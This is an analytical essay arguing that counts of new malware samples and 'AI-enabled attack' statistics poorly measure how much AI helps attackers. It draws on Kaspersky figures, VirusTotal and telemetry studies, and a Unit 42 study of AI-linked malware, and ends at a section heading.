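# Why counts of new threat variants are a poor measure of AI offensive uplift

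## What a threat count measures and what uplift means

Security companies and public bodies have published counts of malicious software, or malware, for decades. They now also count phishing sites (fake pages built to steal passwords) and newly found software vulnerabilities. As attackers took up AI tools, people began to cite these counts as evidence of how much AI helps attackers. That help is called offensive uplift, the difference between what attackers can achieve with AI and what the same attackers could achieve without it. A count of new threats measures something else, and either can rise while the other stays the same.

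### Samples, variants and families

Malware statistics usually count samples, meaning unique files. Analysts tell files apart by their hashes. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file's entire content. Under the hash standard of NIST, the US standards institute, any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash. If someone alters one unused byte in a password-stealing program, it still steals the same passwords, but it has a new hash and counts as a new sample.

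A variant is an altered version of an existing threat. Microsoft assigns letters in sequence to the distinct versions of a malware family, so that ".AF" follows ".AE". Many published statistics instead count every new sample as a new variant. A family is a group of samples that analysts judge to share code or origin, but its boundaries are unclear. Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues point out in *The Polymorphism Maze* that researchers still lack a precise definition of a family after decades of work, and security vendors sometimes use different names for the same family.

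Most of the gap between samples and families comes from polymorphism, the automatic alteration of a malicious file so that each copy looks different but does the same thing. *How much malware is really out there?* (Sandilands, 2011) gives the extreme example of a polymorphic virus from the 1990s infecting 100 million clean files. This could produce 100 million unique files, which would typically have been counted in 2011 as 100 million pieces of malware, although there is only one virus. In the mid-1990s, analysts could still count viruses properly because there were few enough to take apart one by one, and they could run a virus in isolation to watch how it changed. Later, attackers moved the code that altered the files onto their own servers, where analysts generally could not reach it. Studying a single piece of malware in detail came to take weeks or months, so analysts were left with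 counting files as the practical option.

*A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) examines what such a count contains. It covers the 1,261,882 previously unseen files that one large security company received from its sharing partners on 18 November 2015, a Wednesday chosen because it was busy. Only 172,612 of them (13.7%) were ordinary Windows programs, and about 70,000 of those came from Allaple and Virut, two malware families more than ten years old. Allaple is a worm that writes several different copies of itself onto each machine it infects. Virut inserts itself into other programs, so each program it infects becomes a new sample. About 265,000 other files were firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer. Their presence reflected a product launch, not a change in attacks. VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted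 files through dozens of antivirus engines, had just begun to analyse firmware, had uploaded firmware images in bulk and had asked vendors to do the same.

Counts can come from sharing feeds or from telemetry, the data that a security firm's products send back from customers' machines. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) compared a year of VirusTotal's feed, starting in December 2020, with one vendor's telemetry from tens of millions of Windows devices. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the feed files that antivirus engines flagged also appeared in the telemetry, depending on how many engines had to agree. The big families differed too. Virlock, the third largest Windows family in the feed with 7.9 million samples, appeared on about 3,300 of the vendor's devices. Dotsetupio appeared on 1.1 million devices, but only 198 of its files were in both collections. The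 number of devices therefore tracked how far a threat spread, which the number of samples did not. But Dotsetupio is a "potentially unwanted program", a class that is often more annoying than damaging, so a count of devices doesn't measure harm either.

Some of the inflation comes from errors in collecting and counting samples. Vitale and colleagues found that 3.6% of the samples in their research collections were truncated, usually because of errors during collection. A truncated copy has its own hash, so it can be counted as a new sample. In one family, 80 samples were the same original file cut off at different points. Shadowserver, an organisation that collects malware, explained in *How do you lose 30 million malicious samples?* that its running statistics had overcounted its files by 30 million over eight years.

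### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is a comparison, so a claim about uplift is incomplete without a baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects definitions of the term that contradict each other. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, use it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) reserved it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, which involves no human attacker.

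Even definitions of uplift that involve attackers differ in what they compare the model against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy in which the test is whether a model gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If those tools already include a capable AI model, a new model can provide little uplift by that test even while attackers as a group gain a great deal from AI.

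The baseline is the level of attack or harm to expect in a given year with the same attackers, targets and defences, but no AI. Analysts can't observe this. They can only look at the past, which differs from the present in many ways besides AI. Suppose a count doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year, with no change in how files reach the collector. If it would have reached 80,000 anyway, because a new criminal market opened or a popular program turned out to have a serious flaw, then AI multiplied the count by 1.25, not 2. That result depends on the 80,000, which is a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty with incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow confident attribution because any trend in them may come from AI or from unrelated factors.

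Researchers can estimate a baseline, but they have to make assumptions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated one for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the research organisation SaferAI and partners. Their baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest hacking task in the tests they use. They based it largely on statistics from the preceding two or three years, arguing that few attackers used AI then, and had experts check the values. They acknowledge that the data are limited. Attackers seldom publish anything about failed attempts, victims have reasons to keep quiet and can report only the attacks they notice, and published sources often give widely different values for the same statistic.

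### Two equations

The SaferAI report also supplies a useful way to take harm apart. Murray and colleagues model the expected harm from a type of attack over a year as the product of four factors:

**Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

A count of malware variants, with every new sample counting as one, has a similar form:

**Variants counted = attackers × attempts per attacker × files per attempt × share of files collected**

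The second equation is a simplification that leaves out truncated copies, firmware and the other stray files described above. "Files per attempt" counts only new, distinct files, so it can be far below one. For example, a gang that mails the same attachment to a million people makes a million attempts but adds one sample. Both equations include attackers and attempts, but only the equation for harm includes success and damage, and only the equation for the count includes files per attempt and collection.

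In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 50 attempts in a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $20,000 of damage per success. Together they make 5,000 attempts, succeed 50 times and do $1 million of harm. Each attempt uses 20 new files, half of which reach the organisation doing the counting, so the attackers produce 100,000 files and the organisation counts 50,000. The cases that follow each change one of these assumptions.

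| Change from the starting case | Expected harm | Variants counted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $1 million | 50,000 |
| 200 files per attempt instead of 20 | $1 million | 500,000 |
| 4% of attempts succeed instead of 1% | $4 million | 50,000 |
| 100 attempts per attacker instead of 50 | $2 million | 100,000 |
| All files collected instead of half | $1 million | 100,000 |

If AI produced the change in files per attempt, a headline could truthfully report ten times as many variants even though no victim was worse off. Harm would quadruple with no change in the count if AI made the attackers four times as likely to succeed. In the last two rows the count doubles, in one case because attacks doubled and in the other because the collector signed up more partners, and the count alone doesn't show which happened.

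### When more files do mean more harm

The example assumes that the probability of success stays fixed as the number of files grows, which may not hold. Attackers alter files mainly to get past antivirus software that recognises earlier copies. If the altered files evade detection, using more of them per attempt can raise the probability of success, so harm rises with the count, though not necessarily in proportion. If going from 20 files to 200 raised the success rate from 1% to 2%, harm would double while the count grew tenfold.

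Palo Alto Networks' *Getting a Handle on the Scale of Modern Malware* (2013) describes more than 26,000 samples from real company networks that none of the tested antivirus products recognised when the samples were found. Analysts found that over 40% of them were related when they examined the files' contents rather than just their names and hashes, so many altered copies of the same malware did get past antivirus. However, the company sells network security, and its figure covers only files that antivirus had already missed, so it doesn't show how often altered files evade detection in general.

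van Liebergen and colleagues come closer to a rate. In their VirusTotal data, about 600,000 samples, or 0.3% of the new ones, drew no detection from any engine on first scan and were later flagged by at least four. The median delay before engines caught up was seven days. Meanwhile 62% of new samples matched a known family at first sight. On these numbers the great majority of new hashes bought their makers little against the engines taken together. That is a hard test for an attacker, though, who needs to beat only the product on the victim's machine, and the researchers consider their figure conservative. It also varies a good deal: among the larger families the share of samples that started out undetected reached 9.5%. Both studies predate today's AI models, so neither can settle how well AI-altered files do. They do show what to ask of a rising count, namely how many of the new files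 got past a defence that would have stopped the old ones.

### Volume, efficacy and target uplift

Murray and colleagues divide uplift into kinds that correspond roughly to the factors of harm. Volume uplift is the factor by which AI changes the number of attacks attempted:

**Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, baseline)**

Efficacy uplift is the increase AI brings in the probability that an attack succeeds, again as a ratio:

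**Efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success at baseline**

If AI accounts for the whole change, the row with 100 attempts per attacker has a volume uplift of 2, and the row with 4% success has an efficacy uplift of 4. Either ratio can fall below one when a tool hinders its user. The two ratios are also linked, because attacks that succeed more often waste fewer resources and may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

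Target uplift is the degree to which AI lets an attacker take on larger or better defended victims. Murray and colleagues give no simple formula for it. They compare how attacks on small and large targets change as AI improves. In the invented example, target uplift would mostly appear as more damage per success. If the same attackers moved to better defended companies that lose $400,000 per break-in, and their success rate fell to 0.5%, the threat count would stay at 50,000 and break-ins would fall from 50 to 25, but damage would rise from $1 million to $10 million.

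Dividing each equation by its own baseline gives the change in harm as volume uplift times efficacy uplift times the change in damage per success. It gives the change in the count as volume uplift times the change in files per attempt times the change in the share collected. Volume uplift is therefore the only one of the three kinds of uplift that enters the count directly, and one can infer it from the count only after establishing that files per attempt and the share collected stayed constant. Polymorphism makes it hard to assume that files per attempt did.

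Other measures capture some of what a count leaves out. A novelty-weighted count gives new families or techniques more weight than altered copies, so producing many files per attempt inflates it less. Another measure estimates the money, time or skill needed for one successful attack, which helps show who can attack and how often they can try. An outcome-based measure records what attacks achieve, such as systems compromised or money lost. It comes closest to measuring harm, but attributing a change to AI still requires a baseline.

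## Half a million new malicious files a day

Every December the antivirus company Kaspersky publishes the average number of malicious files that its systems find in a day. The latest release, *The number of the year* (2025), reports an average of 500,000 from November 2024 to October 2025, 7% more than the year before. The data come from the Kaspersky Security Network, the company's telemetry system, so the figure depends on who its customers are and what reaches their machines.

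Kaspersky's description of the figure has changed. Kaspersky (2016) explained in a footnote that its number covered files that had gone through internal detection systems. The count excluded new malicious files that the company's products had caught automatically on users' devices. Kaspersky (2017) again gave a number of "new" files from its in-lab systems. The 2025 release calls the files simply malicious, without the word "new", and doesn't repeat the exclusion. The method may well be the same. But if the count now includes files caught on users' devices, some of the growth since 2017 comes from the change in definition.

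The total also mixes very different kinds of files. In 2017, 78% of the daily files were malware in Kaspersky's narrower sense, 14% were viruses, and the rest were advertising software, which the company doesn't consider malicious by default. Viruses had that share even though, by Kaspersky's account, they had lost much of their importance five to seven years earlier. Every program that a virus infects is a new file, so a few old viruses that are still spreading can supply 50,000 files a day.

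The company does not attribute the rise to AI anywhere in its 2025 release. It reports that detections of password stealers rose by 59% and detections of spyware by 51%. Its head of threat research, Alexander Liskin, links both increases to attackers' use of stolen passwords to get into corporate networks. Detections and files are different units, but the 7% rise in the total does not show such a large shift in what attackers were using.

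### The series since 2011

The table below combines the releases already mentioned with Kaspersky (2015) and Kaspersky's *The cyber surge* (2024). It omits 2018 to 2022, and the 2023 value is calculated from the 14% rise Kaspersky reported for 2024.

| Year | Malicious files per day | Change on previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2011 | 70,000 | |
| 2012 | 200,000 | +186% |
| 2013 | 315,000 | +58% |
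| 2014 | 325,000 | +3% |
| 2015 | 310,000 | −5% |
| 2016 | 323,000 | +4% |
| 2017 | 360,000 | +11% |
| 2023 | about 410,000 | |
| 2024 | 467,000 | +14% |
| 2025 | 500,000 | +7% |

The daily count of new malicious files grew by about 36% a year from 2011 to 2016 and by about 5% a year from 2016 to 2025. The 36% average is rather misleading, since nearly all of the early growth came in the first two years and the count then barely changed until 2016. The steep growth had ended nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

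In 2015 the daily count of new malicious files fell by 15,000, while the number of users attacked rose by 5%, according to Kaspersky. Two years later the company recalled that it had begun to wonder whether criminals were reusing old malware instead of writing more. Reuse would explain both numbers, because an old file that attacks a new victim adds nothing to a count of new files. From 2017 to 2025 the daily count rose by 39%, but 29.4% of users' computers met at least one online malware attack in 2017, compared with 27% of users in 2025. Computers and users aren't quite the same unit, and Kaspersky may have changed how it classifies web attacks, but there is no sign that the typical customer's exposure grew with the file count.

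The company's ability to find malware also changed. Kaspersky reported that Astraea, its in-house machine-learning system, found 7.53% of the malware added to its cloud database in 2012 and 40.5% in December 2016. A year later it credited Astraea with only about 20,000 files a day, under 6% of the total, so the share evidently depends on how it is counted. Vyacheslav Zakorzhevsky, then head of its anti-malware team, offered better detection as one possible reason for the rise in 2017: "With every new upgrade, we can identify more malware than before". Defenders' use of machine learning was thus helping to push the count up years before ChatGPT.

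The daily count of new malicious files grew by only about 2% a year from 2017 to 2023, then by about 10% a year from 2023 to 2025. AI may have contributed to the faster growth. But the rise in 2017 was just as large, and Kaspersky suggested that it came from ransomware, programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and improvements in its own tools.

Counts from other companies swing much more. Symantec's annual *Internet Security Threat Report* counted 669 million new malware variants in 2017 and 246 million in 2018, a fall of 63%. Kaspersky's daily figure for 2017 works out at about 131 million files over the year, a fifth of Symantec's total. A single prolific malware family, such as Kotver, a Trojan (malware that poses as something harmless) active at the time, could produce a swing like Symantec's, but the annual totals alone don't show whether Kotver was responsible. If all other malware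 had stayed level, one family would have had to supply about 423 million of the 669 million variants and then vanish. Whatever the cause, the fall is unlikely to mean that attackers lost nearly two thirds of their ability in 2018.

### How one program becomes endless files

Making new files was already cheap in 2011, by which time attackers had moved the polymorphic engine, the code that alters each copy, onto their own servers. In outline, such a server works like this:

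1. The attacker writes one working program, for instance a password stealer, and puts it on the server.
2. Someone clicks a link in an email, and their browser asks the server for the file.
3. The server runs the stealer through a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine to unpack it. The server picks a new encryption key or adds some random bytes, so the packed file matches no earlier one.
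4. The victim opens the file. The routine unpacks the original stealer in the computer's memory, and it steals passwords as before.
5. The next person to click receives a file with a different hash.

The number of unique files then depends only on the number of downloads. Fifty such servers, each with 10,000 downloads a day, would produce 500,000 new files a day from at most fifty programs. Security companies also add to the total. As Sandilands pointed out, modern malware generally doesn't copy itself, so an analyst who wants to see a second version has to catch the infection again or download another copy. Each download from such a server creates another unique file.

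Detection also became harder when analysts lost access to the engine. They could previously catch every form of a virus with a few efficient signatures (patterns that antivirus software looks for). Now each product has to recognise a stream of files, and analysts don't know the rule that generates them.

### Why slow growth doesn't mean AI gave attackers nothing

A server could already make a new file with almost no effort, so AI could hardly make this easier. A count of files is therefore a poor measure of AI's effects. An attacker who uses a language model to write a more convincing email, or to find a way through a company's network, can break into more machines without using more files. Another might use a model to rewrite a whole program so that it gets past products that recognise the packed copies. This could be a serious advance, but it would add only one file to the count, just as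 changing a random byte would.

The series also lacks a baseline for how the count would have changed in 2025 without AI. The count fell by 5% in 2015 and rose by 11% in 2017, and language models had no part in either change. If it would have fallen by 5% in 2025 without AI, the actual rise of 7% means that AI made it about 13% higher than it would otherwise have been. If it would have risen by 11%, the actual count was about 4% lower than expected. The series doesn't show which baseline is right, and even the right one would only give AI's effect on the number of files. To find AI's part in the malware itself, analysts have to look for signs of it in individual samples.

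### One day's files under examination

Analysing the files shows how much of the flow comes from old malware. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied one day's intake at a security company, drawn from up to 17 organisations, including national computer emergency teams, malware trackers, other security vendors and VirusTotal. They left out the company's own telemetry, partly for privacy reasons. Of the 1.26 million new files, they concentrated on the 172,612 ordinary Windows programs.

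The researchers first looked up how more than 50 antivirus products on VirusTotal labeled each program, and used a tool called AVClass to reduce the conflicting labels to a single family name. Then they ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. AVClass could place 118,605 of the programs (69%) in 1,057 families. Allaple accounted for 54,097, nearly a third of all the Windows programs, and the ten largest families, including Allaple, made up 53% of the total. The other 1,047 families shared 27,578 files, an average of about 26 each. A count of families would give each of them the same weight as Allaple.

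These files were new mainly in that their hashes were new. Of the day's files, 89% had first appeared on VirusTotal that day or the day before. Yet antivirus products almost immediately recognised most of the Windows programs they would ever recognise. Five or more products already flagged 126,440 of the programs when the researchers first looked them up, shortly after collection, and 129,797 when the researchers had everything scanned again a year later.

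The remaining 54,007 programs had no clear family name, and it is tempting to see them as the new threats. But 32,532 of them did nothing malicious in the sandbox. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues ran these in a second sandbox that used different technology and found an explanation for nearly half:

| Why the program did little or nothing | Programs |
|---|---:|
| Corrupted file | 9,869 |
| Missing a component it needed | 4,413 |
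| Had a graphical interface and waited for a user | 869 |
| Crashed | 723 |
| No explanation found | 16,658 |

Some of the unexplained programs may have been malware that detected the sandbox and hid its malicious behavior. The company's engineers had set up the sandbox to defeat most such tricks, but no one can rule out that some worked. The corrupted files, by contrast, can't infect anyone.

This was one busy day in 2015, at one company, and the mix of families will have changed since. The company's weekly intake also fell 45% in three weeks, from 8.67 million files in the week of the study to 4.75 million. Over a year, it received 8.35% more files on weekdays than at weekends, a bigger difference than the 7% growth in Kaspersky's figure in 2025. The researchers say busy days may be caused by malware campaigns, people submitting whole collections of files, or chance.

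They also cite an earlier study of samples from advanced persistent threats, which are long, targeted intrusions, often by groups working for governments. Most of those samples had been in collections for months or years before anyone discovered the attacks, because no analyst had chosen to look at them. A daily total counts each of these samples the same as one of Allaple's 54,097 copies.

### A year of files from VirusTotal

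The study of VirusTotal's feed by van Liebergen and colleagues is larger and more recent. Between December 2020 and December 2021 they collected 328 million scan reports on 235 million files, of which 209.6 million were new to VirusTotal. For the first eleven months they didn't have room to store every report, so they kept only those in which at least one antivirus engine had flagged the file. An average of 515,000 new flagged files arrived every day during those months, which ended about a year before ChatGPT came out.

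A third collector, the German testing institute AV-TEST, reports a similar number. On its statistics page, *Malware*, it says it receives over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs a day and notes that many samples are active only for a short time. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because similar totals can come from largely different files, given how little VirusTotal's feed overlapped with one vendor's telemetry.

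A newer version of AVClass matched 62% of new files to a known family at first sight. The other 38% weren't necessarily new threats, because some files get only generic labels that name no family, and others are harmless. In the final month, when the researchers kept every report, 53% of new files had no detections at first. These included both ordinary software and malware that every engine had missed.

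The largest families dominated this feed much less than those in the 2015 study. The three largest Windows families, Berbew, Dinwod and Virlock, made up about 24% of the Windows files in the feed, while Allaple alone had made up 31% of the programs in the earlier study. Van Liebergen and colleagues found 4,900 families with at least 100 samples each and concluded that highly polymorphic families don't dominate the feed as a whole. Known families still account for most new files, but the common belief that nearly all are copies of a handful of old viruses is too strong, at least for 2021.

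Counts also depend heavily on where the files are collected, as the last month of the study shows. For that month, the researchers compared the volume of the whole feed with that of the vendor's telemetry.

| | VirusTotal's feed | Vendor's telemetry |
|---|---:|---:|
| All files seen | 39.8 million | 686.5 million |
| Files detected as malicious | 14.8 million | 1.9 million |
| Malicious share | 37% | 0.3% |

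The telemetry covered 17 times as many files as the feed, but the feed held nearly eight times as much malware. The two sources used slightly different tests: a file in the feed counted as malicious if at least four engines flagged it, and a file in the telemetry if the vendor's own software raised an alert. The researchers think the gap is mainly due to which files each source collects. People send VirusTotal files that they already suspect, and they may hold back files they know to be clean because these can contain private data. Telemetry records whatever is on customers' machines, which is mostly harmless software, much of it rare. The number of malicious files in circulation that month could truthfully be given as 14.8 million, based on the feed, or 1.9 million, based on the telemetry.

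Even within the feed, the count of malicious files depends on how many engines must flag a file. At least one engine flagged 47% of new files on first sight, and at least four flagged 41%. With about a million new files a day, requiring four engines instead of one lowers the daily count by some 60,000, which is more than the 33,000 by which Kaspersky's daily figure grew in all of 2025.

Vendors' decisions about what to share can also change the total. The number of files new to VirusTotal grew until 2019 and then fell through 2021, and the researchers suggest that some vendors may have begun to share less. To test how much one vendor held back, they took a random sample of one million malicious files that the vendor had detected but that were missing from the year's feed. VirusTotal had never received 89% of them.

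Berbew, the feed's largest family with 19.4 million samples, appeared on fewer than 2,000 of the vendor's devices, even fewer than Virlock. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it includes only files whose exact hashes turned up in both places. When every download produces a new hash, the copy on a victim's machine is unlikely to be the one that someone uploaded. Polymorphism raises a family's sample count and can also hide infections from a search by hash, so neither number reliably shows how many people the family infected.

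### What the count is good for

Counting unique files makes sense for people who run detection systems. A product has to classify every file with an unfamiliar hash, even if the file is another copy of Allaple. Kaspersky said in 2016 that it relied on automated analysis because too many files arrived each day for people to process by hand. Sandilands had described the same pressure five years earlier, when customers would not wait for protection while analysts studied each family properly.

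Both studies had to work around this volume of files. The company that supplied the 2015 files asked Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues to spread their experiments over several months to avoid disrupting its daily work. The VirusTotal researchers tried three ways of grouping related files, and only the simplest, which groups files that match on a single feature, could keep up with the daily intake. That method sorted all 235 million files in 15 hours and turned up 190,000 that no engine had flagged but that sat in groups made up mostly of known malware. A firm needs to know how many files are coming to decide how much storage to buy or which method will still work next year.

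By the same reasoning, if AI led attackers to produce ten times as many distinct files, defenders would have to spend more even if no additional attack succeeded, and a count would be the right way to notice this. But a count of malicious files covers only a small part of the load. In the month that van Liebergen and colleagues compared, the vendor's software queried its central service about roughly 686.5 million files and raised alerts on 1.9 million, so more than 99% of the files it had to check were not in the malware count.

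## Malware linked to AI: 405 samples, 12 seen on protected machines

Some security researchers now collect AI-linked malware separately from other files. The size of such a collection doesn't show whether any of it reached a victim, so Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, checked. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (Sara McBroom, Unit 42, 2026) describes 405 samples, of which only 12 appeared on computers running the company's protection software.

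### What counted as AI-linked

The samples came from WildFire (the company's own sandbox service), VirusTotal and published research. Unit 42 included a file if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached victims or how its makers branded it.

At one extreme, malware consults a language model while it runs. LAMEHUG, which the Russian group Fancy Bear used against Ukrainian government bodies in 2025, is an example. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), it contains ready-made prompts, including one that asks for commands to copy a user's office documents into a single folder. It sends the prompt to a Qwen model over the internet and uses the commands that come back. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reported that Google had found at least five malware families that use AI by November 2025. At the other extreme, Unit 42 included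 cryptocurrency miners whose only connection with AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename. In between, the malware runs like any other, but its author had a model write some of the code.

Unit 42 then looked up the 405 hashes in customers' records. Cortex XDR, the company's software for monitoring computers, had recorded 12 of them (3%) between December 2024 and June 2025, not counting test accounts. WildFire had received about 15 to 20 of the 405 samples from customers' firewalls and computers between June 2024 and June 2025.

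### Why most of the files never reached a customer

Unit 42 concludes that about 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes, in research collections and on VirusTotal. The most common type was code published to demonstrate a technique. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw the money. Many of the programs could attack only the computer they ran on or addresses inside a private network. Many also kept detailed debugging logs, which a real attacker would have switched off. These programs had also arrived in a single upload from a university or a security research group.

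Companies testing their own defences supplied more of the files. They submit publicly reported AI malware to see whether their products catch it, often several times in a short period and during office hours. The rest was ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many samples fell into each group, but the grouping shows how a count of AI malware can rise without any attacker being involved. If ten researchers each publish a demonstration of AI ransomware, VirusTotal may gain ten AI-linked samples even though nobody has been attacked.

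The conclusion fits the fake AI applications less well. Unit 42 calls them real threats to the people who download them, and those people may not be Palo Alto Networks customers.

### The twelve files on customers' machines

| Malware | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---:|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a model wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe finder | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
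| Oyster backdoor, in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write installers of this kind |
| Rhadamanthys, a program that steals information | 1 | Earlier reports placed it in an AI-enabled chain of infection |
| A file posing as part of the antivirus product 360 Total Security | 1 | It arrived alongside lures with AI branding |

The study's text mentions seven FunkSec files, but its list of hashes has eight, which is the number needed for the total to be twelve. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the twelve as calling a model while running. The last file in the table is linked to AI only by what came with it.

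FunkSec's developer built seven versions in six days, under several project names. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign that a language model helped. That is possible, but a programmer can change one setting and rebuild a program in minutes, so the number of builds is weak evidence about who or what wrote the code.

Recipe Lister reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but as one of 405 samples, it adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the share that reached customers.

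### Is 3% a low figure?

The 3% is not unusually low for malware on VirusTotal. Van Liebergen and colleagues found an overlap of 1.2% to 1.8% between VirusTotal's flagged files and another vendor's telemetry. At that rate, five to seven of Unit 42's 405 samples would have turned up on customers' machines, fewer than the twelve that did.

The comparison is rough. The VirusTotal feed contained huge numbers of polymorphic copies, many of which probably existed on only one machine. Unit 42 chose its samples individually, took some from published research, and may therefore have favoured malware already noticed in real attacks. To show that AI-linked malware reaches victims less often than other malware, Unit 42 would have needed a second set of samples not linked to AI, gathered from the same places and checked against the same records.

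The search could also have missed real attacks. Unit 42 looked for exact hashes, so altered copies would not have matched. The records end in June 2025, fourteen months before the study appeared. They also cover only organisations that pay for the company's products, which leaves out machines with little protection, where crude malware has its best chance.

Palo Alto Networks says its products blocked every sample that would have reached a customer, and Cortex XDR did raise alerts on all twelve. But a file could enter the study only after someone had recognised it as malware and linked it to AI. An AI-written program that nobody recognised as malware would be missing from both the 405 samples and the alerts. Palo Alto Networks also benefits from the finding that existing products are good enough, because it sells them, and outsiders can't check its telemetry.

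The study can't show whether AI raised or lowered malware's success rate, because it doesn't count attempts for most of the 405 samples and has no figures for malware made without AI. Kovacs (2026) nevertheless covered it under the headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Unit 42 itself had come close to this claim when it concluded that malware authors have not yet managed to use AI to get past defences.

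### The WildList

Antivirus researchers had already tried to separate the threats in their collections from those infecting real users. In the 1990s they knew of thousands of viruses, but only a small percentage seemed to be causing infections. The researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, which recorded viruses that reporters around the world had confirmed on users' machines. Testing organisations came to rely on it when they rated antivirus products. Bontchev, who worked for an Icelandic antivirus company and was one of the reporters, explained in *The WildList* how misleading the reports could be.

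Some infections produced several reports. If a customer sent a virus to a partner of Bontchev's company, the partner would pass it to the company's developers, and both firms might then report it to the WildList as if each had found it independently. Users who ran two antivirus products sometimes reported the same infection to both makers.

Far more infections went unreported, because users generally contacted their antivirus company only when its product failed to detect or remove a virus. Alan Solomon, who ran an antivirus company, demonstrated this with a virus called Cascade. Almost nobody was reporting Cascade any more, and some researchers thought it had died out. Solomon released a version of his product with the Cascade removal routine deliberately disabled, and his company soon received many reports from users who couldn't get rid of the virus. Cascade had been spreading all along,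 but the popular products had removed it so smoothly that users had no reason to report it.

Bontchev estimated the size of the gap for another virus, Groov.A, which spread through Microsoft Word documents. Whenever it copied itself on a Windows 98 machine, it sent a file to his company's server. The company received several hundred thousand of these files. Bontchev concluded that the virus had infected tens of thousands of machines, allowing for an average of five to seven copies before a user discovered the infection. Over the same period, his company received two reports with a sample of the virus, which the WildList required.

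Bontchev wanted antivirus products to report infections automatically, with the user's consent. Telemetry now does this, so a virus like Cascade would show up in Unit 42's records even if the software removed it without trouble. But telemetry has the opposite bias from the WildList. The WildList's reporters heard mainly about viruses that products had failed to handle, while a vendor's alerts record only what its product caught. Bontchev also worried that people would run automatic reporting on collections of viruses that had never infected anyone. Unit 42 ran into a similar problem when it found companies uploading known AI malware as a test.

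### Attacks with little or no malware

The day after the study appeared, Unit 42's leaders gave reporters a much more alarming account. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Sam Rubin, a senior vice president, calling AI "a generational shift in cybersecurity". He described an attacker who used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in less than 10 hours, which he estimated would have taken at least 10 days before AI.

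The two accounts are compatible, because an attacker can break into a network without bringing any new malware. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracks campaigns in which AI agents carried out intrusions with standard tools. The agents left recognisable traces of how they operated, but a search for AI-linked files would not look for those traces. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) investigates an attack in which the intruder used agents to breach a company's network within hours. More generally, CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. The intruders logged in with stolen passwords and used administrative tools already on the victim's systems. If AI helped them, a collection of malware samples would not show it.

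Unit 42's position had also changed. In an earlier article, Unit 42 reported no meaningful shift in what AI-enabled attackers could do and partly blamed market demand for "AI impact" for making such attacks look more common than they were. Palo Alto Networks now sells a service called Frontier AI Defense, so it has a commercial interest in both the alarming account and the reassuring one.

### Every attack by a group that uses AI

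CrowdStrike reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", meaning groups that have used AI, rose 89% in 2025. It shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in the headline of its press release (CrowdStrike, 2026). Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, then reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

A count of attacks by AI-enabled groups can include attacks that didn't involve AI. If a gang used a chatbot to translate one phishing email and then carried out 100 break-ins exactly as it did the year before, the count would include all 100. CrowdStrike doesn't define "AI-enabled adversary" where it presents the figure, so readers can't tell how much AI a group must use to qualify.

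The measured increase also depends on when a group joins the list. Suppose ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks a year. If five of them used AI in 2024 and nine did in 2025, attacks by AI-enabled gangs would rise by 80%, from 500 to 900, even though the total number of attacks stayed the same. An analyst who followed the same nine gangs through both years would find no increase. CrowdStrike says that most groups that took up AI attacked more often than in 2024, which suggests that it followed the same groups, but it doesn't explain its method.

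Even a real 89% rise would have to be compared with the change among groups without AI that year. If those groups had increased their attacks by 40%, the growth factor for groups with AI would be only 1.35 times that of the others (1.89 divided by 1.40). Part of that difference could arise because busy and well-funded groups may adopt AI sooner, and because investigators have more chances to catch a busy group using it. CrowdStrike's own assessment of AI's effect is milder than its headline. It says that AI has mainly improved established techniques, and it found LAMEHUG not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

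Kaspersky has reported even faster growth in attacks that disguise malicious or unwanted software as popular AI services. *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026) reports more than 33,300 such attacks on small and medium-sized businesses from January to April 2026, almost five times as many as a year earlier. In a similar worldwide count by Kaspersky (2026), fake ChatGPT applications made up 49% of more than 92,000 attacks. Such figures show that ChatGPT's name is good bait, but criminals can use the name without using AI.

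### The withdrawn claim about ransomware

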